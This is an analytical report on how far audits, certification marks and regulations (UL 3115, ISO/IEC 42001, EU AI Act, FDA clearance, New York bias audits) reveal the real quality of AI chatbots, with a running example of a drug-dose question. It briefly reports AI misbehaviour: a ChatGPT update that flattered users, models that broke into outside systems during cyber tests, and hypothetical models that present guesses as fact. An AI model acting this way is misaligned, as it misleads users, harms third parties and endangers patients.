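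Grades from public inspectors can also mean little. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade did little to help diners choose. In New York, a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at a later inspection, so it was poor evidence of how clean the restaurant was when someone ate there.

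### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they examine no longer choose and pay them. Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory hired its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

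For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid at 233 factories, chosen at random from 473. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The other factories went on hiring auditors as before.

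Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A clean report was nearly worthless, since most factories that broke the limit also got one. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some of the same auditing firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the change did not come merely from finding more honest auditors.

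The factories in the reformed group also polluted less. Once the regulator could see which ones were breaking the rules, the worst polluters had more reason to clean up. This matters for the wider disagreement about audits because the reform made a ritual audit useful without new pollution standards or measuring techniques.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the bonus. It also concerned reports to a regulator rather than marks for the public. Consumers might misread even an honest report, as many people misread drug approval.

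### Which features make a mark track quality

| Mark or report | Who does the checking | Who chooses the checker | How well it tracks quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE mark on most goods | The maker | The maker | Hardly at all |
| TRUSTe's seal | Largely the website itself, with a review by TRUSTe | The website | Worse than no seal |
| BBBOnLine's seal | The Better Business Bureau | The website | Probably slightly better than no seal |
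| Hygiene grades | Public inspectors | The authority | Well enough in Los Angeles to guide diners, poorly in San Diego and New York |
| Gujarat audits, old system | An outside auditor | The factory | Very poorly |
| Gujarat audits, reformed | An outside auditor | A random draw | Much better |

An outside check is not enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors were outsiders under both systems. The freedom to shop for a lenient checker seems to do more harm than payment alone, and payment is most likely to corrupt the result when the maker has that freedom. BBBOnLine charged its members but may still have kept bad sites out. Drug companies pay the FDA fees to review their products, but they can't take a weak application to a more lenient US regulator.

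Checkers also need some risk of getting caught if they do the job badly. Auditors in the reformed system knew that engineers might repeat their measurements. But TRUSTe relied heavily on complaints, which work badly when users can't easily tell whether a site protects their data. For example, a user who gets junk mail may not know which site passed on the address.

Compulsory marks prevent adverse selection, but they help people choose only if they can show a bad result. The CE mark and the Los Angeles restaurant grades were both compulsory. Every legal toaster has the same CE mark, whereas a dirty restaurant had to display a C. Grades lose this advantage if almost everyone gets an A. They also have to measure what customers care about and be recent enough to predict what customers will get.

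For the man asking about his dose, a mark would be worth most if the chatbot's maker could not choose the examiner, the examiner had tested doses for patients like him, and somebody had repeated a sample of the tests. He would also need to know which version the examiner had tested, because a software update can quickly change a chatbot.

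## What users assume about AI products from the law and the maker's name

People also trust AI products that carry no mark. Some assume that the law already protects them, and others that a company they have heard of would not release something unsafe. Both assumptions are less reliable for chatbots than for many other goods. They are sensible for those goods because the law keeps a lot of dangerous food and medicine off the shelves and famous companies have much to lose.

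### A privacy law that seldom covers chatbots

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). Seven of them thought the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US law that protects patients' health information, covered what they told the chatbot.

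One man assumed that a chatbot that could use a research database would be bound by "the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA". A woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists. She had never done so with ChatGPT, but said "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit". Another man expected the same legal protection for health information "whether or not you're doing it through a chatbot, or a counselor", though he may partly have been saying what the law ought to be. Kwesi and colleagues think that users took a chatbot's human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability. Like people who believe that the FDA approves supplements, these users assumed that a real protection extended to something similar that it doesn't cover.

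A sample of 21 is too small to show how common the mistake is. Even if the sample were random, finding seven people who made it would fit a true share anywhere from about 15% to 57%. These participants came from a website for paid research volunteers, who probably know more about technology than most people. The belief had no consistent effect on behaviour. The man who mentioned the database took no precautions and called privacy concerns "irrelevant", but the one who expected a counsellor's confidentiality still used an ad blocker and software to hide his location.

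HIPAA usually does not apply because it depends on who holds the information, however sensitive it is. The US health department's guidance for app developers, HHS (2016), explains that the law covers health plans, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their data. It also covers "business associates", such as a company that offers an app on a hospital's behalf. A company in neither group does not have to comply, according to *Covered Entities and Business Associates*. HIPAA can therefore protect what patients type into a chatbot that a company runs for their hospital, but it normally can't protect the same words typed into a public chatbot.

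Some other laws may still help. California, for example, gives its residents some control over the personal data companies hold. But in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that courts can subpoena chatbot conversations, and that terms of service may let companies share them or use them to train models.

Users are unlikely to find this out by accident. Thirteen of the 21 interviewees never read privacy policies. Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, signed up for 12 widely downloaded health chatbot apps. Half showed no privacy policy during sign-up, and only two let users turn off data sharing at that point.

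A company can also encourage the mistake by calling its product "HIPAA compliant". In February 2026, AARP, an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over, and 34% believed that regulations will keep their information confidential if an AI tool makes this claim. AARP calls this incorrect. It could be true of a hospital's chatbot, but the claim is only the company's own statement. A company that HIPAA does not cover may copy the security measures the law requires, but the law would not protect its customers if it later dropped those measures.

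Many people use chatbots without believing anyone protects them. In AARP's survey, 57% were unsure who would have access to health information they gave to an AI tool. KFF found in early 2026 that 65% of those who had shared personal medical information with AI were worried about its privacy. The 18 people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues often knew the risks of confiding in a chatbot but could not afford a therapist or did not want to burden their friends, so correcting a false belief about the law would not have given them an alternative.

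### How "wellness" products avoid medical rules

A user may also assume that a chatbot that discusses illness has passed a medical regulator's examination. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that low-risk software falls outside this definition if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle, without reference to disease. The FDA also generally chooses not to enforce its device rules against low-risk products whose makers say that healthy habits may reduce the risk of certain chronic diseases.

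The FDA reissued this policy in January 2026, in *General Wellness*. Claims to promote relaxation or manage stress count as wellness claims, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). Kwesi and colleagues give the example of Replika, a companion chatbot. Its maker can avoid the stricter rules by advertising that it helps to "calm anxiety" without saying that it treats an anxiety disorder.

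The maker's claims therefore largely determine which rules apply, but the danger depends on how people use the product. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. A company can sell a chatbot only as a general assistant and still have millions of customers who use it for diagnosis. The man with seven medicines would be right to think that the FDA examines medical devices, but it may not have examined the chatbot that gave him his dose.

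### Believing that someone tests AI, and wishing that someone would

Pollsters often ask whether people want the government to test or regulate AI, but seldom whether people think it already does. We can learn little about the second question from answers to the first. Someone may support testing because they think nobody does it, or because they think the government already does and should continue.

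Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 US adults surveyed in June 2026 supported independent review of AI systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But these surveys measured attitudes, and the COVID-19 vaccines showed that few people may act on an approval even after saying it would sway them.

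Some survey questions don't separate wanting AI to be regulated from believing that it already is. Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to "maintain" rules for AI safety and data security, but the word "maintain" suggests to respondents that such rules exist. In 2023, Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues asked 982 US adults to imagine that their doctor used AI to check photographs of their eyes for damage from diabetes (*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, 2026). The statement "It is important to me that the FDA has approved this AI tool" was fairly or very true for 67% of them, but a respondent could easily take it to mean that the FDA had approved the tool.

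In the same survey, people who were comfortable with the tool cared more about approval, although the researchers had expected them to care less. One explanation the researchers offer is that even comfortable users treat approval as a proxy for safety and effectiveness. If so, some of that comfort may come from assuming that the FDA has vetted the tool, but the researchers did not ask about this.

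The closest evidence on the belief is a 2025 survey of 47 countries, in which 43% of people thought their country's existing AI laws were sufficient, while 70% thought AI regulation was required (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 2025). KPMG, a consultancy that worked on the survey, published separate results for individual countries. The table uses figures from *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025) and *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025).

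| Country | Aware of any AI rules or policies there | Think current safeguards are sufficient | Think AI regulation is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 10% | 30% | 77% |
| New Zealand | 6% | 23% | 81% |
| China | 49% | 69% | 63% |

In all three countries, more people were satisfied with the safeguards than knew of any AI rules. Even if everyone who knew of a rule was satisfied, at least 20% of Australians, 17% of New Zealanders and 20% of Chinese respondents must have thought the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any AI rules. These people seem to have assumed that AI was being overseen. But some of them may have been thinking of general consumer law or the companies' own precautions. And in Australia and New Zealand, most people did not think the safeguards were sufficient, so there is no sign that the public as a whole is complacent.

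People can also be unaware of rules that exist. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimated from survey answers that a respondent with no interest in AI had a 93.2% chance of not having heard of the EU's AI rules, and that even a very interested respondent had a 59.8% chance. People who haven't heard of these rules but assume that the law protects them may happen to be right.

In the United States, the assumption that the government tests AI is partly true. A June poll by AIPI (2026), an American policy institute, described federal officials working with major AI companies so that government experts could test the most advanced models before release. News had broken in April that the White House was considering a formal review process, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*. The tests described in the poll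 would look for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model could pass them all and still give the wrong drug dose for someone with weak kidneys.

Most Americans also do not trust the institutions that would oversee AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly, yet 49% used chatbots. Low trust in institutions evidently does not stop people from using AI, so their use does not show that they believe somebody has checked it.

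### What a valuable name can guarantee

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how a company's name can give it a reason to keep promises even when no court would enforce them. They assumed that a seller can save money by secretly lowering quality, and that buyers who discover this stop buying from it. The seller does better by staying honest if customers pay enough above cost that the future profit it would lose exceeds what it would save by cheating. Money spent on building a brand strengthens this incentive, because the seller can't get it back once the name is ruined.

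Suppose a chatbot company expects to earn another $200 from each subscriber and could save $3 per subscriber by skipping its dose tests. If every subscriber noticed the resulting errors and left, the company would lose $200 per subscriber to save $3. If only 1% noticed and left, it would lose an average of $2 per subscriber, so skipping the tests would be profitable. The company's name therefore protects users only if more than 1.5% of them would notice the errors and leave.

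Klein and Leffler assumed that news of bad quality reaches all buyers, and it often does when a fault is obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it validated whatever they said. Vecchione and colleagues note that OpenAI later admitted it had not considered the problem serious enough to stop the launch. But with credence goods such as advice on doses, most users never learn of a failure.

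Researchers and journalists can partly make up for this. AARP cites an independent evaluation in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the seriousness of 51.6% of the medical emergencies tested. If 5% of the subscribers in the example cancelled because of a news story about such a result, the company would lose $10 per original subscriber, and testing would pay for itself again. This outside scrutiny is a good reason to prefer a famous company's product to an obscure app, because nobody may study the app's errors and its maker can start again under another name. However, this reason applies only to the kinds of failure that outsiders test.

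Users seem to distinguish between AI companies. Several people interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues chose Anthropic's Claude over ChatGPT for personal matters because of the privacy protections that Anthropic advertised at the time. One used Claude for wellbeing "because of the reputation that ChatGPT has earned for itself" and because they thought Anthropic protected data better. These reasons are more specific than trusting whichever company is biggest. But these users still relied on the company's own account of what it did with their data, which they could not check. Even an accurate account would not show whether the advice was good.

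### The same advice from a nurse and a chatbot

Experiments can test how much a name matters by changing the supposed source of advice. For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg asked 1,502 US adults in July 2025 to read three conversations in which a fictional person sought health advice. The questions were whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether a woman should freeze her eggs.

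The researchers randomly assigned each participant one adviser for all three conversations: a licensed nurse called Nurse Dobson, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which they described as a general tool not built for clinical use. The first two columns of results below combine the cholesterol and chest scenarios.

| Named adviser | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether to follow it (1 to 4) | Competence of the adviser (1 to 7) |
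|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

People trusted the human nurse slightly more, and rated all three advisers above the middle of the scale for competence. The "AI nurse" did no better than ChatGPT, although it was described as medically trained and ChatGPT's description included a caveat. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's familiar name may have made up for its lack of specialisation, or that participants did not notice the difference because each saw only one adviser. An experiment with an unknown general chatbot and an AI nurse from a famous company could separate the effect of fame from that of specialisation.

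The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. In the cholesterol and chest scenarios, participants who read surprising but accurate advice rated its credibility at 3.12, while those who read advice that fitted common expectations rated it at 3.46. The gap was larger for chest discomfort (0.48) than for diet (0.20). People apparently checked the advice against what they already believed, more strictly when more was at stake. This check made accurate advice seem less credible here, and it wouldn't help people judge a dose in milligrams, about which most have no expectations. In such cases the name may influence them more than it did in the experiment.

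In the same study, people who were sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Some users may like a chatbot partly because no medical institution is behind it, so a hospital's endorsement might do little to increase their trust.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much the source matters in ordinary use, because the researchers removed anyone who failed to identify the adviser when asked. It also measured opinions about what a fictional patient should do. Even the surprising advice was accurate, so the results cannot show whether the nurse's title would have led people to accept errors.

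Nurses and chatbots also differ far more than two AI companies do. In their survey, Carmona Clavijo and colleagues came closer to comparing developers by asking how comfortable people would be with different makers of the eye-screening tool. On a four-point scale, average comfort was 2.45 for hospitals, 2.34 for private companies such as Google and IBM, and 2.32 for companies that run patient portals. These differences are small, but each respondent answered about a general type of maker and never saw a tool's output. It is therefore still largely unknown how much a particular AI company's name changes people's reliance on the same answer.

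### Whether a leading name predicts guessing

If users do go by the maker's name, they need it to predict the behaviour they care about. Someone asking about a dose, for example, needs to know whether a model that doesn't know the answer will decline to give one or will guess and present the guess as fact. Suppose two equally famous companies, A and B, have two models each, and every model knows the answers to 70% of the questions people ask. The models differ only in how often they guess on the other 30%, and for simplicity every guess is wrong.

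| Imaginary company and model | Guesses when it lacks the right answer | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, first model | 60% | 20% |
| Company A, second model | 20% | 8% |
| Company B, first model | 40% | 15% |
| Company B, second model | 10% | 4% |

About one in five answers from A's first model would be wrong, compared with one in 25 from B's second. A user who assumed that any famous company's chatbot admits when it doesn't know something would be badly mistaken about some of these models. All four know the same amount, so testing only their knowledge would not reveal the difference.

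The company's name is somewhat informative in this example, because B's models guess less on average (25%) than A's (40%). But a user would have to see the test results to know that, and could then use those results to choose a model instead of relying on the name. A's two models also differ from each other far more than the two companies' averages do. And because companies replace their models every few months, a company's reputation may be based on a model it has since replaced.

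A low guessing rate doesn't make a model good, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. A model could also guess freely and still make few mistakes if it knew nearly everything. A rate measured on general questions might not hold for questions about drug doses. Only tests that put the same questions to real companies' models can show whether a company's name predicts how often its model guesses.

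### Why silence can look safer than disclosure

A company's reputation depends on the failures people hear about, and the company often decides whether to disclose them. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic published a report on incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A reader who had seen no such report from a smaller rival might conclude that the rival's models were safer.

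A company whose models cause four serious incidents in a year might search thoroughly, find all four and publish them. Another company's models might cause ten, of which it finds five and publishes none. The public would see four incidents from the first company and none from the second, and would prefer the second even though its models caused more. If customers leave after a disclosure, the first company loses business on top of what it spent on the search, which gives it a reason to search less.

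A shrewd customer would treat a company's silence about problems as a bad sign only if he knew that the company had probably found some. Most users know too little about how companies test their models to judge whether it had. Disclosure does not prove that a company is careful, since it may publish an incident because a journalist was about to. Knowles and Richards count the public withdrawal of a harmful system as good for trust in the institutions around AI, but the effect depends on whether people see the withdrawal as evidence that the checks work or that the product is dangerous.

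Vecchione and colleagues want the law to require companies to report chatbot incidents to state attorneys general, along with how often their risk-detection systems miss real problems or raise false alarms. This would make the comparison fairer and a short list of incidents more informative. But a company that barely looked for problems would still have little to report, so someone outside the company would have to examine how well it had looked.

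## What AI audits and certificates examine

The assurance a mark on an AI product can give depends mostly on what the examiner looked at and who the examiner was. An examiner can look at a company's procedures, documents about one product, or how the product behaves under test. The examiner may be the maker, an auditor the maker pays, or a public body. Bogen (2025), in a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, also sorts AI assessments by their scope and the assessor's independence. The man asking about his seventh medicine would gain most from a test of doses run by somebody the maker didn't choose, but most schemes on offer in December 2026 don't provide one.

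### Certificates for how a company is run

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI rather than the AI products themselves. To get the certificate, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself regularly and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that it does these things.

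The standard sets no maximum error rate. Two chatbot companies could both hold the certificate even if one's chatbot recommended five times as many harmful doses as the other's, as long as each company had a documented way of deciding how much error to accept. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, because the company decides where its management system applies.

Cassels (2026), in *Seeq secures responsible AI certification*, reported that Seeq, which makes analytics software for industry, had gained ISO/IEC 42001 certification after an independent assessment verified that it operates an AI management system. A mine manager who reads only the headline might mistake the certification for a test of the software's predictions.

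Some newer ratings also grade organisations. AIQA Global, a Chicago firm, scores companies from 0 to 200, with 100 as the average, using 250 data points on topics such as oversight, technical robustness and staff training. In *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026), the firm's managing director says it was trying to grade how ready a business is to adopt AI as it changes, but a well-prepared company can still buy a bad chatbot. AIQA also hopes to give every publicly traded company at least a "shadow" rating based on its disclosures, which would reward good disclosure even if the company's practices were poor.

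In November AIQA Global added a seal for products, which it announced in *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). As the title suggests, the seal is meant to reassure buyers about how a company runs the AI in its product, which is separate from how often the AI is right.

TRUSTe's web seal, which in 2006 was more common on untrustworthy sites than on trustworthy ones, is now also used for AI. Its owner, TrustArc, presents the seal as a sign of "unwavering commitment to AI governance and responsible data practices". A TrustArc employee guides the customer through the assessment, and the customer gets a report on the gaps to close. The process may well improve how the customer handles data, but the seal still concerns the customer's programme for managing AI.

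### A safety mark that rests on documents

UL Solutions, an American company best known for testing electrical goods, launched one of the most prominent certifications for AI products in November 2025. UL Solutions (2025) said that its assessments would focus on nine qualities, including reliability, fairness, security and freedom from bias. Products that meet the requirements, which UL published as UL 3115, may earn the UL Mark, which the company uses generally to show compliance with safety requirements.

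The first two certificates followed in March 2026, one for software that manages energy in data centres and the other for a system that runs buildings. UL Solutions (2026) said its evaluations had "confirmed the robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability" of both systems. A president at Qcells, which makes the energy software, said the certification showed that people and AI agents could safely optimise energy together.

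Two months later, UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that UL was delivering the service "entirely through document review", without physical testing. Customers send in documents that show how they built their systems. Later in the interview, he said "we test how a system responds under different conditions". He may have meant tests that UL plans to run, or tests that the makers run and UL reads about. Either way, a buyer who knows the UL Mark from toasters would probably assume that UL had run the software and tried to make it fail.

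Slone said that UL does not declare AI safe "in a broad sense", and that a certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time. UL expects to monitor products and recertify them. These conditions are sensible, but they appear in an interview on UL's website, which a buyer who sees the mark may not have read.

Document review can still find real faults. Suppose a chatbot maker applied for this kind of mark for a product that gives drug doses.

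| What is wrong with the chatbot | Whether a review of documents would find it |
|---|---|
| The maker never tested doses for people with weak kidneys | Yes, if the reviewer looks for those results |
| The maker's own tests found many harmful doses | Yes, if the maker submits them |
| The maker ran the tests badly or left out the worst results | Only if something in the documents gives it away |
| The chatbot gets a particular combination of drugs wrong, and nobody has tried it | No |
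| An update after the review made the doses worse | Not before the next review |

A dishonest maker could pass such a review, though a careless one would often fail. Other product marks have a similar basis. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* certifies that a product has undergone "a thorough governance and compliance review". The engineering association IEEE assesses products against ethical criteria that depend on each product's initial risk profile. In a lower tier, individual licensed assessors give products a basic review. IEEE states that these reviews do not meet its certification requirements, but a customer would have to know that "assessed" is a lower level than "certified".

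One scheme from the standards company BSI comes closer to examining how a product behaves. A firm called iVolution built an "AI board member" that gives company directors information for decisions, and it wanted an outsider to confirm its advertised performance figures. BSI reviewed the evidence, interviewed people and verified the figures. This kind of check can expose inflated claims, but it covers only the claims the maker chooses to make. A medical chatbot could get its politeness score verified without anyone checking the doses it recommends.

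### When makers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the law's requirements, before a maker can put the CE mark on a high-risk AI system. For most systems on the law's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, the maker does the assessment itself by checking its own quality management and technical documents against the law. But makers of systems that identify or categorise people by their physical traits need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied official European standards.

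The AI Act normally requires an outside check of AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. A CE mark on AI diagnostic software can therefore mean that outsiders examined it, while on a program that ranks job applicants it usually means that the maker checked it. The law requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their makers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions, but it does not set a minimum for all systems.

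As passed, the law would have applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. On either timetable, a system on sale before its deadline needs no assessment until its maker significantly changes the design. So for now, the lack of a CE mark on a hiring program is little reason to distrust it.

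A general chatbot that people ask about medicines counts as high-risk only if its maker intends it for medical use, so the wording of an advert matters here as much as it does under the American rules on wellness products. Makers of the most powerful general models have separate duties, including testing for large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on who would be qualified and independent enough to test such models from outside.

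California's Senate Bill 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, also makes companies assess the risks their own companion chatbots pose to children. Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, explains that from July 2027 an operator must complete this assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must examine foreseeable harms, from financial to emotional, and record which research and benchmarks the operator relied on and what the operator did about the results. The law can cover a general assistant if it sustains a human-like relationship over many conversations.

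Brinsa complains that with most AI rules "Governance lives in the document. Behavior lives in the session", and praises this law for trying to close the gap. The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from, for example, claiming to be sentient or encouraging a child to rely on it emotionally. A chatbot can break such a rule over many messages even if no single message does, so a useful test would have to follow long conversations. But the assessment before launch is still a document that the operator writes, and it will show how the chatbot behaves only if the operator tests the chatbot well. The man's dose is outside its scope because he is 74.

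### Public review of medical AI

The FDA reviews evidence about how medical AI behaves, but it "clears" most of these products rather than approving them. To get clearance, the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and raises no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. This seldom requires a new clinical trial of the kind a drug needs.

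The evidence behind an approval is often limited. Eric Wu and colleagues studied public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had permitted between 2015 and 2020 (*How medical AI devices are evaluated*, 2021). The makers of 126 devices had used only retrospective data, such as old scans, rather than following patients whose doctors were using the device. The summaries for 93 did not report testing at more than one site. A program can do well on scans from one hospital and worse on scans from another with different machines and patients.

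Even so, a cleared X-ray program has advantages that a chatbot with an ISO certificate lacks. Somebody has compared its output with the right answers, a public body has read the results, and its label states what it is for. The FDA can also accept a plan in which the maker describes which parts of the software it expects to modify and how it will test each modification. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. The clearance still covers the modified software, but the FDA depends on the maker to follow the plan for each new version.

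### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined the tools' outcomes for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum ratio for using a tool. It also doesn't require a test of whether the tool finds good workers. A program that picked applicants at random would get nearly perfect ratios, close to 1.

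For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has a good reason to conclude that its managers, rather than the tool, make the decision.

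The city's enforcement looked weak when outsiders checked it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. New York's experience supports the Center for Democracy and Technology's view that the law is too narrow, but the comptroller's findings suggest that a wider law would also need an agency that looks for violations.

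### Proposals for more outside checks

American proposals now go well beyond hiring. Some of those described in the Center for Democracy and Technology's September 2026 review would require independent audits of particular uses. Others would create "independent verification organizations" to certify models against specific claims or requirements, set up a single testing body, let a government agency approve systems before release, or place outside examiners inside AI companies. Only government approval resembles drug approval. A verification organisation could resemble either UL or a Gujarat auditor, depending on who chooses it and what it has to test.

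CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment has fewer conflicts of interest and draws on a wider range of expertise than a company's internal review. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select.

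Outside assessors may not be checking a company's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that some mainly supplement a developer's own staff by designing specialised tests or adding capacity at busy times. This work is useful, but a customer who hears that outsiders tested a model may wrongly assume that they also judged it fit for release.

Several large AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies that such access does not guarantee useful results. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangements for independent evaluation will provide meaningful oversight. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the independent assessments under a recent White House deal on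 AI, and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so it could gain business from stricter rules about who may do them.

Britain has tried to build up its AI auditing industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projected that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Firms independent of both the makers and the users of AI were a relatively small part of that market. The government of the time planned a voluntary code of ethics for the profession and an £11 million innovation fund. These measures might improve the skills and conduct of the people behind future certification marks, though they don't create a mark for products.

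The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the assurance field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, suggests that professional associations should vet applicants, publish lists of members, investigate complaints and expel offenders. Without such oversight, an auditor who approves a dangerous chatbot may face no penalty.

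The main schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who examines |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's procedures | An auditor the organisation pays |
| UL's mark for AI products | Documents about one version and use | A certifier the maker pays |
| CE mark on hiring or credit software | The maker's quality system and technical documents | The maker |
| California's SB 1119 | Risks to children before a launch or major change | The operator |
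| FDA clearance | The maker's evidence about the device, including test results | A public body |
| New York's bias audit | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor the employer or vendor hires |

Auditors may prefer to examine procedures and documents because these are easier to judge. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, cites a comment that AI audits should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be held liable for false assurance. An auditor can safely say whether a company has a risk policy, but could be sued for misjudging whether its chatbot is safe enough, which depends on what people ask it and how much error is tolerable.

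### Why AI is harder to test than a drug

Even a well-funded public body would find a chatbot harder to certify than a pill. Once a drug is approved, its maker has to keep producing the same molecule and needs the FDA's agreement before making major changes to the manufacturing process. An AI company can change its product overnight. If it updates a chatbot every two months and an examiner tests it once a year, customers use the tested version for about two months a year.

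The EU and California both require a new assessment after a "substantial" modification, so someone has to decide which changes qualify. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter users, which shows that a change can greatly alter behaviour without looking like a new product. The makers know most about each change, but they also save money if it counts as minor.

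A chatbot's uses are also open-ended, while a drug's are limited. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, though doctors may prescribe it for others. Suppose an examiner wants to test a chatbot on every combination of 1,000 drugs, five levels of kidney function and four age groups. That takes 20,000 questions, or almost 20 million if each patient also takes one other drug from the list, and the man takes six others. The examiner has to test a sample and hope the results hold for the rest. CDT adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

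Third, a good average can hide inconsistency. Suppose two chatbots each get 97% of dose questions right. The first always fails on the same 3 questions in every 100, while the second has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers a question. If an examiner asks every question once, the two score about the same. If the examiner asks each question five times, the first gets all five answers right on 97% of the questions, and the second on only about 86% (0.97⁵).

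Two chatbots that both score 97% on questions about drug doses can endanger users in different ways. The first gives most people the right dose every time but gives a few people the same wrong dose every time, so asking again does not protect them. The second has a 3% chance of being wrong each time anyone asks. A person who asks it about the same dose every month has a 31% chance of at least one wrong answer in a year, but may notice that the answer has changed. Users could not tell which kind of chatbot they had from a certificate that quoted only the 97% score.

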